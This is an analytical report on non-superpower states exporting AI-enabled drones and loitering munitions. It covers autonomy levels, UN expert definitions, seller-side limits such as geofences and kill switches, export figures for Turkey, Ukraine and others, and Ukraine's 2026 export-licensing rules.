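# Middle powers as exporters of military AI, and the limits built into what they sell

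## What are middle-power exporters and military AI?

Middle-power exporters are states other than the United States and China that develop advanced weapons and sell them abroad. Many of them now sell military AI, meaning software trained on data that helps a weapon or a commander navigate, recognise targets, plan or decide. Much of it is built into armed drones and loitering munitions, which are drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves by striking a target. The seller may keep some control over how a weapon is used after the sale, through a promise the buyer signed, a lock in the software, or the buyer's need for parts and updates.

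### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is. In *The Middle Power Moment*, Patrick (2026) traces the idea to the sixteenth-century Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero and finds that there is still no accepted list of middle powers or threshold for qualifying as one. The oldest definition surveyed in *The Concept of Middle Powers and Their Strategies* (Fernández Aparicio and Pandey, 2026) ranks states by resources such as GDP, population and military spending, and counts those in the middle. A later one counts states that build coalitions and prefer to act through international institutions. Fernández Aparicio and Pandey find this later definition circular, because it uses the same conduct to define the group and to prove membership.

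The more recent *Middle Powers*, by O'Sullivan, Mitter and Yusuf, defines a middle power as a state that has positioned itself between Washington and Beijing without committing fully to either, matters to the economy and security of its region, and can influence at least one global issue. This definition suits the study of diplomacy better than the study of the arms trade. The project's thirteen case studies include Turkey but omit Israel, South Korea, Ukraine and Iran, all of which sell military AI. This report therefore uses the term for any state other than the United States and China that can develop and export advanced weapons, whatever its wealth or alliances. *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* (Soliman, 2025) similarly defines middle powers in military AI by their combination of advanced technology and an independent foreign policy.

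Russia meets this definition but fits it badly. Patrick points to its large nuclear arsenal, its imperial ambitions and its seat on the UN Security Council, and Vision of Humanity's *The Great Fragmentation* (2026) places it among the great powers, one tier below the two superpowers. Russia can protect its customers by vetoing an arms embargo, which Turkey and South Korea cannot do, so lessons from Russian sales do not easily apply to them.

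Iran is hard to classify for different reasons. CIRS, a research centre at Georgetown University in Qatar, counts it among six regional middle powers, together with Turkey and Israel. *Iran as a Middle Power Balancer* (2025), an article in an Iranian journal, faults Tehran for pursuing regional hegemony without a realistic view of what that would take. Iran also hardly stands between the superpowers, since a US-led coalition attacked it in 2026. A Chatham House table of middle powers with national AI strategies includes neither Iran nor Russia. Iran still belongs in the comparison because it exports drones and has less reason than most sellers to respect rules that its adversaries write.

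### From remote control to weapons that pick their own targets

At the low end of autonomy, a person flies the drone by radio, watches its camera feed and gives the order to strike, while software does little more than keep the aircraft steady. With terminal guidance, the operator still chooses the target, but software steers the drone through the last stretch, even if the radio link fails. This is very useful near a front line, where jamming is heaviest close to the target. At the high end, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Its crew might set an area, a time window and a type of target, and would not need to see the object it hits.

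Terminal guidance is harder to distinguish from autonomy than it seems, and diplomats have spent years trying to define the difference. They meet as a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts especially harmful arms. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered any combination of weapon and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still falls into this category if a person only sets the parameters of the target. In September 2026 the treaty's 128 states agreed on a revised version, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The wording has no legal force. In November the treaty's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Jurist's *UN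 arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Shortly before the experts adopted their text, the group's chair explained for the record how to read it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Two of the chair's points matter for exports. One concerns who picks the targets. If the people planning an attack have identified a particular formation themselves, they have picked the targets. If they name only a class of objects, and the system works out which ones to hit, the weapon falls within the description. Suppose two crews send drones against tanks. One crew marks a column on the screen and the software tracks it. The other tells the drone to hit any tank inside a box on the map, which leaves the choice of targets to the software.

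The chair also said that a weapon's capability decides whether it counts as autonomous, whatever its designers intended. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a single loitering munition may switch between a mode in which a person authorises the strike and one in which the AI carries it out. On the chair's reading, such a munition would seem to count as autonomous even if its owner only ever used the supervised mode. The chair's statement left open whether a seller could take it out of the category by locking the autonomous mode in software.

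Autonomy does not require AI, either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals. Its tracking functions are simple and its behaviour is predictable. Newer weapons use neural networks, which learn from example images what a vehicle looks like and make errors that are much harder to foresee.

Some military AI, such as command software, has no weapon attached. It sorts surveillance data, drafts reports, and proposes targets or plans; an officer then decides, and another unit fires. The UN experts' wording does not cover such a program by itself, because the program does not engage targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would subject it to the same oversight as weapons, arguing that it can influence a lethal decision without carrying it out and that commanders may defer to bad advice. A munition works wherever the buyer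 takes it, but command software often runs on servers and needs a steady supply of data and the vendor's engineers, so the seller can often withdraw it by ending the service.

### Inside an AI-enabled strike drone

Before a flight, the operator loads a route and perhaps a target type at the ground station. During the flight, the drone's camera feeds images to a small onboard computer, where a trained model marks objects that look like targets, and a radio link sends the picture back to the ground station. In a supervised weapon, the operator confirms one of the marked objects, then the computer steers towards it and the munition strikes. A seller could build in a limit at any of these steps.

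| Part | What it does | What a seller could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe and engine | Carries everything else; sets range and load | Sell a shorter-range version; control the supply of spare engines and parts |
| Sensors | Cameras, heat imagers and a satellite-navigation receiver supply pictures and position | Fit a weaker camera; use the position reading to enforce map boundaries |
| Onboard computer | Flies the aircraft and runs the recognition software | Accept only software that carries the seller's digital signature; set an expiry date |
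| Trained model | Labels objects in the picture and follows the chosen one | Leave out some types of target; keep the training data and tools |
| Radio or satellite link | Carries pictures down and commands up | Hold the encryption keys or the satellite subscription; track the drone; send a command that disables it |
| Ground station | Gives the operator screens, controls and mission planning | Require a licence or log-in; record missions; lock the autonomous mode |
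| Munition | Destroys the target | Ration resupply; make the drone reject other makers' munitions |

All of these limits follow from how such drones work, but that does not prove that any seller uses them. Officials have hinted at kill switches, which let the seller disable a delivered weapon remotely, but such hints are weak evidence when they come from an official who wants to sell a weapon or worry a rival.

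The trained model sets these drones apart from older ones and is the hardest part for a buyer to take over. The buyer receives a large file of numbers, and can run it without being able to correct it or see why it labels one shape a tank and another a tractor. Corrections are sometimes urgent, because models tend to fail on scenes unlike those in their training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that a weapon tested only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics, even if its training data covered both. A buyer in a new climate, or facing an enemy who has changed camouflage, needs new images and further training, and whoever holds the original data and tools is best placed to provide them. Exporters guard the data and tools closely. At the September meeting, Turkey's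 delegate asked for the record to show that nothing in the experts' report obliges states to share source code or training data sets.

A seller can disable a drone in flight only if the command reaches it, and terminal guidance exists so that a drone can finish its attack without a link. The better a weapon copes with jamming, the less a seller can do to it in flight. The seller can still act earlier, at the ground station or through keys that expire, or can build a limit into the drone before delivery. One such limit is a geofence, software that stops a weapon from working inside or outside set map boundaries. A geofence needs a reliable position reading, and jammers attack satellite navigation too. The designer therefore has to decide what the weapon does when it loses that reading. If it locks, an enemy with a jammer can disarm the buyer, but if it keeps working, the buyer can defeat the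 geofence by blocking the satellite receiver.

### Written conditions, technical controls and dependence

Written conditions are the oldest kind of limit. They usually take the form of an end-user certificate, a signed promise by the buying state about who will use the goods and for what. The certificate often comes with re-export consent, the seller's right to approve or refuse any transfer to a third party. Both aim to prevent diversion, in which weapons reach users or serve purposes the seller did not approve. Neither changes the weapon itself, so a buyer who breaks the conditions suffers no immediate loss. The seller can complain or refuse the next order.

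Technical controls, such as tracking, geofences, locked modes and kill switches, are built into the hardware or software. They can work without the buyer's cooperation, but the seller has to design them in before delivery, and a buyer with good engineers may find and remove them. Many resemble the controls UN experts proposed in a December 2025 draft. The experts asked states to limit what types of target an autonomous weapon can attack on its own, for how long, over what area and how many times. They also asked that users be able to deactivate such weapons in time, or that the weapons destroy or neutralise themselves. The experts intended these controls for the state using the weapon, but the manufacturer writes the software and can keep control of some settings.

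A buyer can depend on the seller even if the weapon contains no hidden device. If the seller ends support, a drone will still fly at first, but spare engines and munitions will run out, and its recognition model will fall behind the enemy's latest vehicles. The need for new software, data or keys to keep a weapon effective is called update dependency. How much leverage this gives the seller depends on the buyer's situation. A state at war that fires munitions daily will feel a cut-off far sooner than a state at peace with full stockpiles. The seller may itself depend on foreign suppliers of chips, engines or satellite services, which can attach their own conditions, known as upstream limits.

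A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it can ask then for the training tools, the keys and a list of every remote function. After signing, it depends on the seller's goodwill to get them. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute note on the meeting page of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

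### Why buyers resent limits and outsiders may want them

Buyers' main objection is that they could lose control of a system when they most need it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which covers both civilian and defence uses of AI, warns that a country relying on foreign systems may keep formal sovereignty while losing practical control. Its most telling example is from June 2026, when a US export-control directive required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls. The directive was not aimed at any particular customer, and an army that plans its strikes with foreign software would face the same risk of losing access by accident. A remote-disable function also creates a military weakness, because an enemy who steals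 the key can use it too.

A buyer that finds a seller's limits too strict may develop its own weapons and become an exporter, with its own rules or none. According to *Uncrewed military systems*, a unit in an online course on arms control, Turkey built its own drone industry after failing to obtain American models, and became one of the most sought-after producers in the world.

People outside the sale have reasons to want limits. Neighbouring states want assurance that a weapon sold for border defence will stay at the border, and humanitarian organisations want fewer weapons that select their own human targets. ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting others to objects that are military by nature. A seller could build the second rule into a model by training it to recognise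 only tanks and radars. But sellers choose limits that serve their own interests. A geofence that keeps a drone away from the seller's ally does not protect a village inside the permitted zone, and a seller that can track every flight may not want to answer questions about what it saw.

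## Which countries sell AI-enabled weapons, and how autonomous are they?

Companies and governments often publish what they earn from selling drones abroad, but rarely how much of it comes from weapons that use AI. An aircraft that a crew flies by radio and a munition that recognises vehicles end up in the same total. This makes sales figures poor evidence of autonomy, though they are good evidence of who has customers. Most public information about autonomy comes from the firms that make the weapons.

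### Turkey

Baykar, Turkey's largest drone maker, finances its own development. Baykar (2026) reported $2.2 billion of exports in 2025, or 88% of its revenue, up from $1.8 billion in each of the two previous years. It has signed export contracts with 36 countries for the Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven armed drone, and with 16 for the larger Akinci. Baykar reports 37 customer countries in all, so 15 of the Akinci's 16 buyers also bought the TB2.

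Baykar's announcement does not name the 37 customer countries, but some buyers have identified themselves. Poland ordered 24 TB2s in 2021, and Romania and Kuwait signed contracts in 2023. The published totals also differ slightly, though this matters less than the missing list of buyers. In Al-Monitor's *Turkey's defense exports reach record $5.79B in first 7 months of 2026* (2026), Turkey's trade minister puts the country's 2025 drone exports at $2.1 billion, slightly less than Baykar claims for itself. Baykar may count services or munitions that the ministry records separately. Yeni Şafak's *Baykar unveils AI-powered K2 and Sivrisinek swarm drones* (2026) reports 38 customer countries and a 90% export share.

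Besides drones, Turkey exports rockets, missiles and smart munitions, which earned $3.7 billion in 2025, according to the same minister, out of total defence and aviation exports of about $10 billion. The head of the defence industry agency put the total at $11.2 billion for the twelve months to July 2026 but did not break it down by product or destination. Al-Monitor also cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which ranks Turkey eleventh among exporters of conventional arms for 2021–2025, with 1.8% of the world total, double its share in the previous five years.

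The TB2, the drone that made Baykar famous, has modest autonomy. It can take off, cruise and land by itself, but a crew on the ground searches for targets through its camera and releases the weapon. Baykar's newer products are more autonomous. The Kizilelma is an uncrewed combat jet, and in May 2026 Baykar signed an agreement with the Indonesian company Republikorp to deliver 12 of them from 2028. A Baykar spokesperson told Kadidal and Sharma (2026), in *SAHA 2026*, that the agreement allows the number to rise to 48. Al-Monitor describes options for up to 48 more, for a total of 60, but only the 12 have a delivery date. The agreement builds on a 2025 joint venture to produce two other Baykar drones in Indonesia, and the partners have also proposed maintenance facilities there.

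STM, a state-controlled engineering company, sells smaller weapons that one soldier can carry. Its Kargu is a loitering munition with rotors that has a range of 10 kilometres and can fly for more than 30 minutes. The Alpagu has fixed wings, weighs under 2 kilograms and can fly for about 15 minutes. STM's *KARGU UAV with Armor-Piercing Warhead Secures First Export Deal* (2025) reports that the Kargu was first exported in 2021 and had been bought by more than ten countries by 2024. One of those countries, which already used the anti-personnel version, then became the first foreign customer for an armour-piercing version.

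Kargu and Alpagu reached the European market in January 2026. According to STM's *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026), the buyer is an unnamed member of both NATO and the European Union. STM will fit the munitions to the customer's armoured vehicles and connect them to battle-management software, which gives commanders a shared picture of the fighting. The company now counts 15 user countries, but that figure covers all its drones, so it cannot be compared with the earlier count for Kargu alone.

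Yaylali's *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* reproduces an image from Azerbaijan's defence ministry of a soldier operating a Kargu during a 2024 exercise in that country. Turkish troops take part in that series of exercises, so the image does not prove that Azerbaijan bought the weapon.

Smaller Turkish firms are entering the market with much cheaper drones. In May 2026 Pasifik Teknoloji told investors through KAP, Turkey's public disclosure platform for listed companies, that it had signed a framework agreement with a defence organisation in a "friendly and allied country". The package includes 100,000 Merküt drones, small first-person-view (FPV) attack drones that a pilot flies using the drone's camera. It also includes 500 larger attack drones, 35 unmanned helicopters and 500 ground units that the company calls autonomous. This would be the company's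 first defence export. Pasifik Teknoloji disclosed neither a price nor a delivery schedule, and a framework agreement usually leaves the actual orders for later, so the 100,000 drones are probably a target rather than a firm order.

### Ukraine: from an export ban to Drone Deals

Ukraine came to the market late, although few countries have used more drones in war. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Kyiv kept its arms makers' entire output for the front. *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs* (Livingstone, 2026) attributes Kyiv's continued reluctance to export to years of struggling to equip an army of one million. Manufacturers disagreed, and the head of one drone firm, F-Drones, argued that foreign orders would let the industry grow and so strengthen the army.

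Ukraine's government returned to the market through the Drone Deal, an agreement between states that companies can then build on. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Drone Deal* (2026) dates the idea to a proposal that Ukraine made to the United States in 2025. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar signed first, agreeing to ten-year arrangements. By early July, Azerbaijan, Latvia and Lithuania had also signed (DroneXL, 2026). Estonia, Denmark and the Netherlands signed on 7 July at the NATO summit in Ankara, bringing the total to nine (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

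Two more Nordic states followed, bringing the total to eleven. Первак's *Україна і Норвегія підписали Drone Deal* reported Norway's signature, and Чиренко's *Україна уклала чергову "дронову" оборонну угоду* (2026) reported Finland's in September. Britain was still preparing its agreement in early December, according to УНН's *Украина и Британия готовятся подписать Drone Deal до конца года* (2026). The European Union's arrangement of the same name does not add a twelfth buyer. EEAS's *EU launches Ukraine defence industrial partnership, Drone Deal and disburses €1 billion* describes it as a set of joint ventures between Ukrainian and European companies.

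In June, President Zelensky gave a larger figure of 27 countries cooperating under the Drone Deal format, 15 of them in NATO (BlackSeaNews, *До Drone Deal долучилися 27 країн*). Less than three weeks later, the Office of the President of Ukraine (2026), announcing the agreement with Denmark, counted nine signed deals and about 20 countries still negotiating. The June figure almost certainly includes both countries that had signed and countries that were still negotiating.

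Drone Deals also do not always include drones. The president's office says they cover joint production, technology transfer, cyber cooperation and the protection of critical infrastructure, among other things. When the first six had signed, DroneXL found that drone deliveries were not yet part of the agreements. Kyiv was selling radar coverage, sensor networks, ground stations and its experience of shooting down Iranian-designed Shahed drones. Gulf states had an obvious use for this in 2026, when a war against Iran was under way nearby. On 1 July the Ukrainian government approved a mechanism that lets Drone Deal partners buy Ukrainian weapons (Janes 2026), so later deals may lead to more hardware.

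The first licensed sale of finished combat drones happened outside this system. On 1 July the State Service for Export Control permitted F-Drones to ship its F10, an FPV quadcopter with an explosive warhead, to the US military. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine clears its first-ever export of finished combat drones* (2026) explains that the company obtained the permit under the older procedure, before the new rules took effect and when Washington and Kyiv had not concluded a Drone Deal. Earlier permits had covered technologies and components.

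The F10 competed in Drone Dominance, a programme under which the Pentagon plans to spend roughly $1 billion on more than 200,000 cheap attack drones by 2027. In the first trials, at Fort Benning in Georgia, the F10 scored 72.9 out of 100 and came sixth of 25 vendors, earning F-Drones a prototype order for 2,000 drones. It helped that the F10 has no Chinese components, which disqualify most commercial quadcopters from US military use. F-Drones announced at the end of July that the 2,000 had arrived, according to LB.ua's *US Army receives first drones exported from Ukraine* (2026). The batch was then still going through formal acceptance, according to Птаховська's *Україна вперше експортувала бойові дрони до США* (2026).

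The F10 sale was a landmark for Ukrainian arms exports, but perhaps not for military AI. Press accounts describe the F10 as a cheap drone with a record against Russian armour. They do not mention target recognition or terminal guidance, and a skilled pilot can fly an FPV drone into a tank without either.

A larger deal with the United States has moved slowly. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine has described a plan under which the United States would buy Ukrainian drones over five years and the two countries would produce some models jointly. In July 2026 the two governments signed a more limited statement of intent, which opens a route for Ukrainian drones to go to the United States for testing, Raufoglu reported in *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation*. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) adds that the US military requests these drones for evaluation, not operational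 use. In September, sources told CBS News that Kyiv was ready to sign the full agreement (*Ukraine ready to sign landmark drone defense deal with U.S., sources say*).

### Israel, South Korea, Iran and newer sellers

Israel has been selling loitering munitions for longer than any other country on this list. Its defence ministry reported $14.8 billion of arms exports for 2024, nearly half of it missiles, rockets and air defence. Drones made up a quarter of the total in 2022, but their share swings widely with a few large contracts. Israeli firms also sell AI in less conspicuous forms. Smart Shooter, whose customers include the British Army, makes a rifle sight that tracks a target the soldier has selected. The soldier holds down the trigger, and the sight releases the shot when it calculates that the bullet will hit.

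South Korea earns most of its arms export income from tanks, artillery and aircraft, but one of its firms, DoDAAM, was early to sell an automated gun, the Super aEgis II. The turret detects people at long range, and DoDAAM sold it to customers in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The company's engineers told Simon Parkin for a 2015 BBC article that the original version could fire by itself. Customers asked for safeguards, so the firm added a step requiring an operator to enter a password before the gun can shoot. Demand made this gun less autonomous, so exporters' claims that they add autonomous features to meet demand may not always hold.

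Iran's best-known export, the Shahed-136, has spread widely without AI. Its crew enters coordinates before launch, and the drone flies to them using satellite navigation and onboard motion sensors. Iran's foreign minister acknowledged in November 2022 that Tehran had sent Russia drones, but said it had sent only a small number, before the invasion. Russia has since built its own version in large quantities. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that it had found a camera and an Nvidia computer in a newer variant. Such hardware could support target recognition, but its presence is not enough to establish what software the drone ran or who chose the target.

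The United Arab Emirates is both a buyer and a seller. Its state-owned arms group, EDGE, makes guided weapons and has shown swarming munitions at exhibitions in Abu Dhabi. Al-Monitor reported that EDGE and the Turkish company Baykar agreed in May 2026 to fit EDGE's guided weapons to Baykar's drones. The Emirates also signed one of Ukraine's first Drone Deals, through which it is acquiring Ukrainian experience.

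India reported defence exports of 236 billion rupees, about $2.8 billion, for the year to March 2025, but it is included here more for its potential than for its record in AI. The best-documented customer for its Nagastra-1 loitering munition is its own army, which has also bought Israeli models. The Nagastra-1's maker says an operator can call off an attack and recover the drone by parachute.

In Europe, young companies have taken the lead. The German firm Stark signed a contract to supply its Virtus loitering munition to a NATO country in northern Europe, with deliveries from February to August 2026, according to UNN's *German startup Stark to supply Virtus drones to a NATO country*. Its larger German rival, Helsing, started as a software company and now builds the HX-2 attack drone, announcing 6,000 of them for Ukraine in 2025. Helsing also contributes to Ukraine's war effort as a producer,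 through a joint production arrangement with Culver Aerospace. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Strengthening Ukraine's Air Defense and Agreements on Drone Deals* (2026) lists the arrangement among the results of Zelensky's April 2026 visits to Germany and Norway.

### What the software does and what a person must do

Exporters describe very different products as autonomous. The word may mean that an aircraft lands by itself, finds its way without satellite navigation, or picks its own target. Only an aircraft that picks its own target would be an autonomous weapon in the sense diplomats have been discussing. Four systems show how tasks are divided between operators and machines.

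| System | What the software does | What a person does | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu (STM, Turkey) | Navigates, processes the camera's images | Detects and confirms the target, orders the strike; can abort | STM |
| Kizilelma (Baykar, Turkey) | Flies the aircraft, including in formation | Baykar has not set out in detail who approves each weapon release | Baykar, from its own tests |
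| Harop (Israel Aerospace Industries) | Flies to an area, waits over it, steers the final dive | Chooses the target on a video feed; can call off the attack | The maker; its use in combat is well documented |
| TFL-1 guidance module (The Fourth Law, Ukraine) | Follows the marked object and steers over roughly the last 500 metres | Flies the drone to the area and marks the target | The maker, and interviews with Ukrainian users |

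STM says its Kargu and Alpagu munitions operate entirely under operator control, both when detecting targets and when attacking them. It also advertises AI image processing, missions without satellite navigation, and swarms. These claims are compatible if one operator controls one munition, but they are harder to reconcile when a single operator launches many at once. STM has not explained whether that person would confirm a target for each. There is little independent evidence about these claims. Yaylali attributes the swarm capability and the resistance to jamming to STM, without a separate test of either. A UN panel's 2021 report on Libya described the Kargu-2 as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, which contradicts STM's account.

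The evidence for the Kizilelma's autonomy concerns flying. Baykar announced in November 2025 that the aircraft had used its own radar to find a jet-powered target drone and had shot it down with an air-to-air missile. A month later the company showed two of them flying in close formation without remote pilots. Both feats are difficult, and Baykar filmed them. But shooting down a single target drone at an agreed time and place reveals little about how the software would tell a hostile aircraft from a friendly or civilian one, or whether it would be allowed to decide. Indonesia's contract could settle the last question for its own fleet, but neither side has published the terms.

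The Harop has the longest combat record of the four. Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020, and footage from the munition's own camera shows it diving at vehicles and air-defence systems. The footage confirms that the weapon can reach and hit a chosen point, but not that a person chose it, because a dive would look the same on film whether an operator supervised it or the software started it. The Harop's predecessor, the Harpy, attacked radars without an operator's approval, so the maker gave the Harop's operator a role by choice, not because the technology required one.

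Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officials, soldiers and developers for a 2025 report published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. She estimated that terminal guidance software raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These estimates come from people with a stake in the technology, and a drone's chances vary with jamming and the pilot's skill. An improvement is still plausible because jamming is heavy close to the target. People still choose the target, which helps to explain why terminal guidance has spread faster than full autonomy.

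Helsing's HX-2 is closer to the boundary between autonomous and other weapons. The company says the drone can search for, re-identify and attack a target without a continuous data link, and that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. An operator in the loop must approve a strike, while one on the loop supervises and can intervene. Neither is possible once the link is lost, so human control depends on whether the operator had already chosen the specific target. If the software can choose the target itself, the HX-2 is an autonomous weapon under the UN group chair's interpretation.

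### Swarm demonstrations and swarms in war

A swarm is a group of drones that exchange data and divide tasks, so that one or two people can direct many aircraft. Swarm demonstrations have become more common as exports have grown, partly because they appeal to buyers at trade fairs. In April 2026, ahead of a defence exhibition in Istanbul, Baykar flew five K2 attack drones together with ten Sivrisinek loitering munitions, which have a range of over 1,000 kilometres. Larger Baykar drones filmed the flight, which took place at the company's own test centre.

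In the swarm test, the Sivrisinek munitions dived on coordinates supplied in advance, and the K2s followed with dives of their own. The test is evidence that fifteen aircraft could keep formation, find their position by comparing camera images with the ground, and arrive together. It did not show that they could search a battlefield and distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, although Yeni Şafak's account credits the AI with detecting and striking targets autonomously when satellite signals fail.

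War removes most of the conditions that help a swarm test succeed. In a test, the company chooses the terrain, weather and hour, and knows where the targets are. An enemy jams the drones' radio links to each other and to the operator, and drones that cannot share data may all choose the same vehicle. Smoke, snow and fresh craters change the ground that visual navigation relies on. Defenders shoot down some of the drones, so the rest must divide the tasks again in mid-attack. Civilians may also be in the area, unlike on a test range. A maker can also repeat a test flight until it works and publish only that one. Quwa, a defence news site, accurately describes the Kargu swarm as something STM has demonstrated.

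Swarms have begun to appear in combat, but they are much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times. The unit usually flew three drones, one to scout and two to carry small bombs. People chose the target area and gave permission to attack, and the drones coordinated which would drop its bomb and when. Swarmer had tested the software with as many as 25 drones, which suggests that demonstrations can overstate what soldiers will trust in routine use.

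### Data, models and software sold without a weapon

Some of the most valuable exports are data. Every day, Ukraine's army collects pictures of real vehicles under nets, in mud and half hidden by trees, which recognition models need for training and most countries cannot produce. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in January 2026 that allies would be able to train AI models on Ukrainian combat data. By then, the government's defence-technology platform, Brave1, and the US software company Palantir had set up a "Dataroom" for Ukrainian developers, starting with data for detecting and intercepting aerial targets.

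Germany has gone beyond a general offer. According to the security council's account of the April 2026 visits, Kyiv and Berlin have an arrangement to exchange battlefield data. Neither government has said publicly which data will be exchanged, whether companies such as Helsing may use it, or whether a model trained on it may go into drones sold elsewhere. The last question matters most for the arms trade, because a third country could benefit from Ukrainian battlefield footage by buying a German drone, without ever dealing with Kyiv.

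Trained models can also be used in other makers' products. In May and June 2025 Helsing's Centaur software flew a Gripen E, a fighter built by the Swedish company Saab, in three test flights over the Baltic. According to the two companies, Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft through simulated long-range air combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A pilot sat in the cockpit throughout and could take over. Centaur could in principle fly any fighter whose maker gives it access to the flight controls, so a country that builds no aircraft could still become an important supplier of the software that flies them.

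More often, exporters sell software along with a weapon. A munition is used only once, but the software that connects it to an army's vehicles and screens may remain in service for decades. STM's contract with its European customer covers links to battle-management and combat-management systems, and the company's general manager describes the sale as an integration and software project that goes beyond a conventional hardware export. STM hopes to extend the work to more of the customer's vehicles.

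## What do sellers forbid their buyers in writing?

Sellers mainly forbid buyers to pass the weapon on without consent. Some also ask buyers to promise to obey the laws of war. Governments impose these conditions through export licensing, in which a firm asks its own government for permission to ship. They rarely publish the certificates buyers sign, so most of what outsiders know comes from the rules officials apply. Ukraine's wartime rules are a good place to start because they are recent and detailed and deal directly with software.

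### A sale under Ukraine's Resolution No. 875

Ukraine's cabinet approved Resolution No. 875 on 1 July 2026, and it took effect on 8 July, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It opened a faster route for exports to states that have signed a Drone Deal. The route is due to last until six months after martial law ends, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Ukraine Introduces New Export Control Procedures*.

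Suppose a Ukrainian firm makes an attack drone with terminal guidance and wants a factory in Denmark to build 10,000 of them under licence. The firm first registers with the State Service for Export Control. Its drone must already be in service with Ukraine's forces or hold an official supply code from the defence ministry, a rule that excludes untried products from the fast-track procedure. The firm must then vet its customer. *The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists grounds for disqualifying a foreign company, including sanctions, Russian owners or managers, and a stake in a company registered in Russia. Intermediaries must pass the same checks.

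The firm must pay for the permit before it knows whether the state will grant it. The fee is 20% of the value of finished products, 30% of the value of components, and, for technology, 20% of the value of everything the licence allows the buyer to build, at the prices Ukraine's own forces pay. Laichter (2026), in *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*, found that a Ukrainian army unit contracted in June to buy small FPV drones for about $513 each. At that price, the firm would pay a fee of about $1 million to license the production of 10,000 drones. Chambers' *new procedure for the export of weapons and defence technologies* finds no mechanism for refunding the fee if the state refuses the permit.

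The State Service then has 30 days to decide. Under the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Simplified export procedure*, it sends the application within three days to the defence ministry, the security service and two intelligence agencies. The ministry has 20 days to reply, or 10 for technology, and the other three have 15. If any of them does not reply in time, the rules count that as approval. *Ukraine's wartime arms exports*, by the Ukrainian anti-corruption watchdog NAKO, welcomes the change from a review that used to take more than three months. But the intelligence agencies are the most likely to recognise a front company, and a sale could now go through because one of them missed its deadline.

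Most of the published grounds for refusal protect Ukraine. The state can refuse if the buyer has hostile links, if the exporter has failed to deliver on its domestic contracts, or if Ukraine's forces want the same product. In the last case, the state must sign a purchase contract within 30 days or give up the objection. Published accounts of the resolution describe no separate test of how the buyer treats civilians, although Ukraine's general export-control law also applies.

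Lawyers disagree about whether Ukraine bans the export of everything on its list of critical goods, meaning products whose export could weaken its defence. According to Chambers, it does. According to World Law Group's *Ukraine Introduces a Special Mechanism for Arms Exports* (2026), these goods instead go to further review by the Interagency Commission, a body attached to the National Security and Defense Council, and the commission may still approve the sale. The defence ministry's announcement supports the view that the list is a ban, but its export portal supports the view that it triggers a review. Either way, the ministry revises the list every quarter, so a buyer cannot assume that a drone it ordered this year will be exportable next year.

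Since the Danish sale transfers technology, the Danish state would have to give four guarantees:

- The recipient will only use the technology, and ownership of the intellectual property will stay in Ukraine.
- Nobody will re-export, resell or hand on the technology, or goods made with it, without Ukraine's prior written consent.
- The factory will build only the agreed quantity, on the agreed terms.
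- Ukraine will receive information about any modifications, including changes to software.

The buyer's government gives these guarantees, even when the customer is a private company. *Ukraine* (2026), a guide for foreign customers by the law firm CMS, predicts that this will be the main bottleneck because a company cannot make its government sign.

The fourth guarantee, which covers modifications, matters most for AI. A Danish engineer who retrains the recognition model for new terrain or camouflage has changed the software, and it is unclear what Denmark would then owe Ukraine. Baker McKenzie describes a duty to provide information about changes. CMS describes a broader duty to send back documentation, materials and "other results" of modifications, which might include the retrained model. Denmark could be reluctant to hand over the model if it had trained it on images from its own operations.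 The clause is valuable to Ukraine because every licensed factory would help to improve the original design.

The guarantee requires Denmark to report changes to Kyiv but does not limit what Denmark may change. If the Danish engineer removed the step in which an operator confirms the target, Denmark would still keep its promise as long as it told Kyiv.

A buyer of finished drones may face fewer conditions. World Law Group reports that the buyer's state must still promise not to transfer the drones to another end user without permission. The American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine considers it unclear whether exports of finished products need state guarantees.

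If the Danish factory later wanted to sell 2,000 of its drones to a third country, it would need Ukraine's written consent, and Ukraine's budget would receive another 20% of their value. At the Ukrainian price, that is about $205,000, or $103 per drone. The charge would be small for a drone sold at Western prices. Laichter notes that the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme set a price of $4,500 for drones with similar key specifications. A Ukrainian firm that exported the finished drone directly at $4,500 might owe $900 if the state calculates the fee on the contract price, which World Law Group says the rules leave open. If the state does use that price, the fee will push firms towards licensing production abroad, where Ukraine has less control over what happens to the drones.

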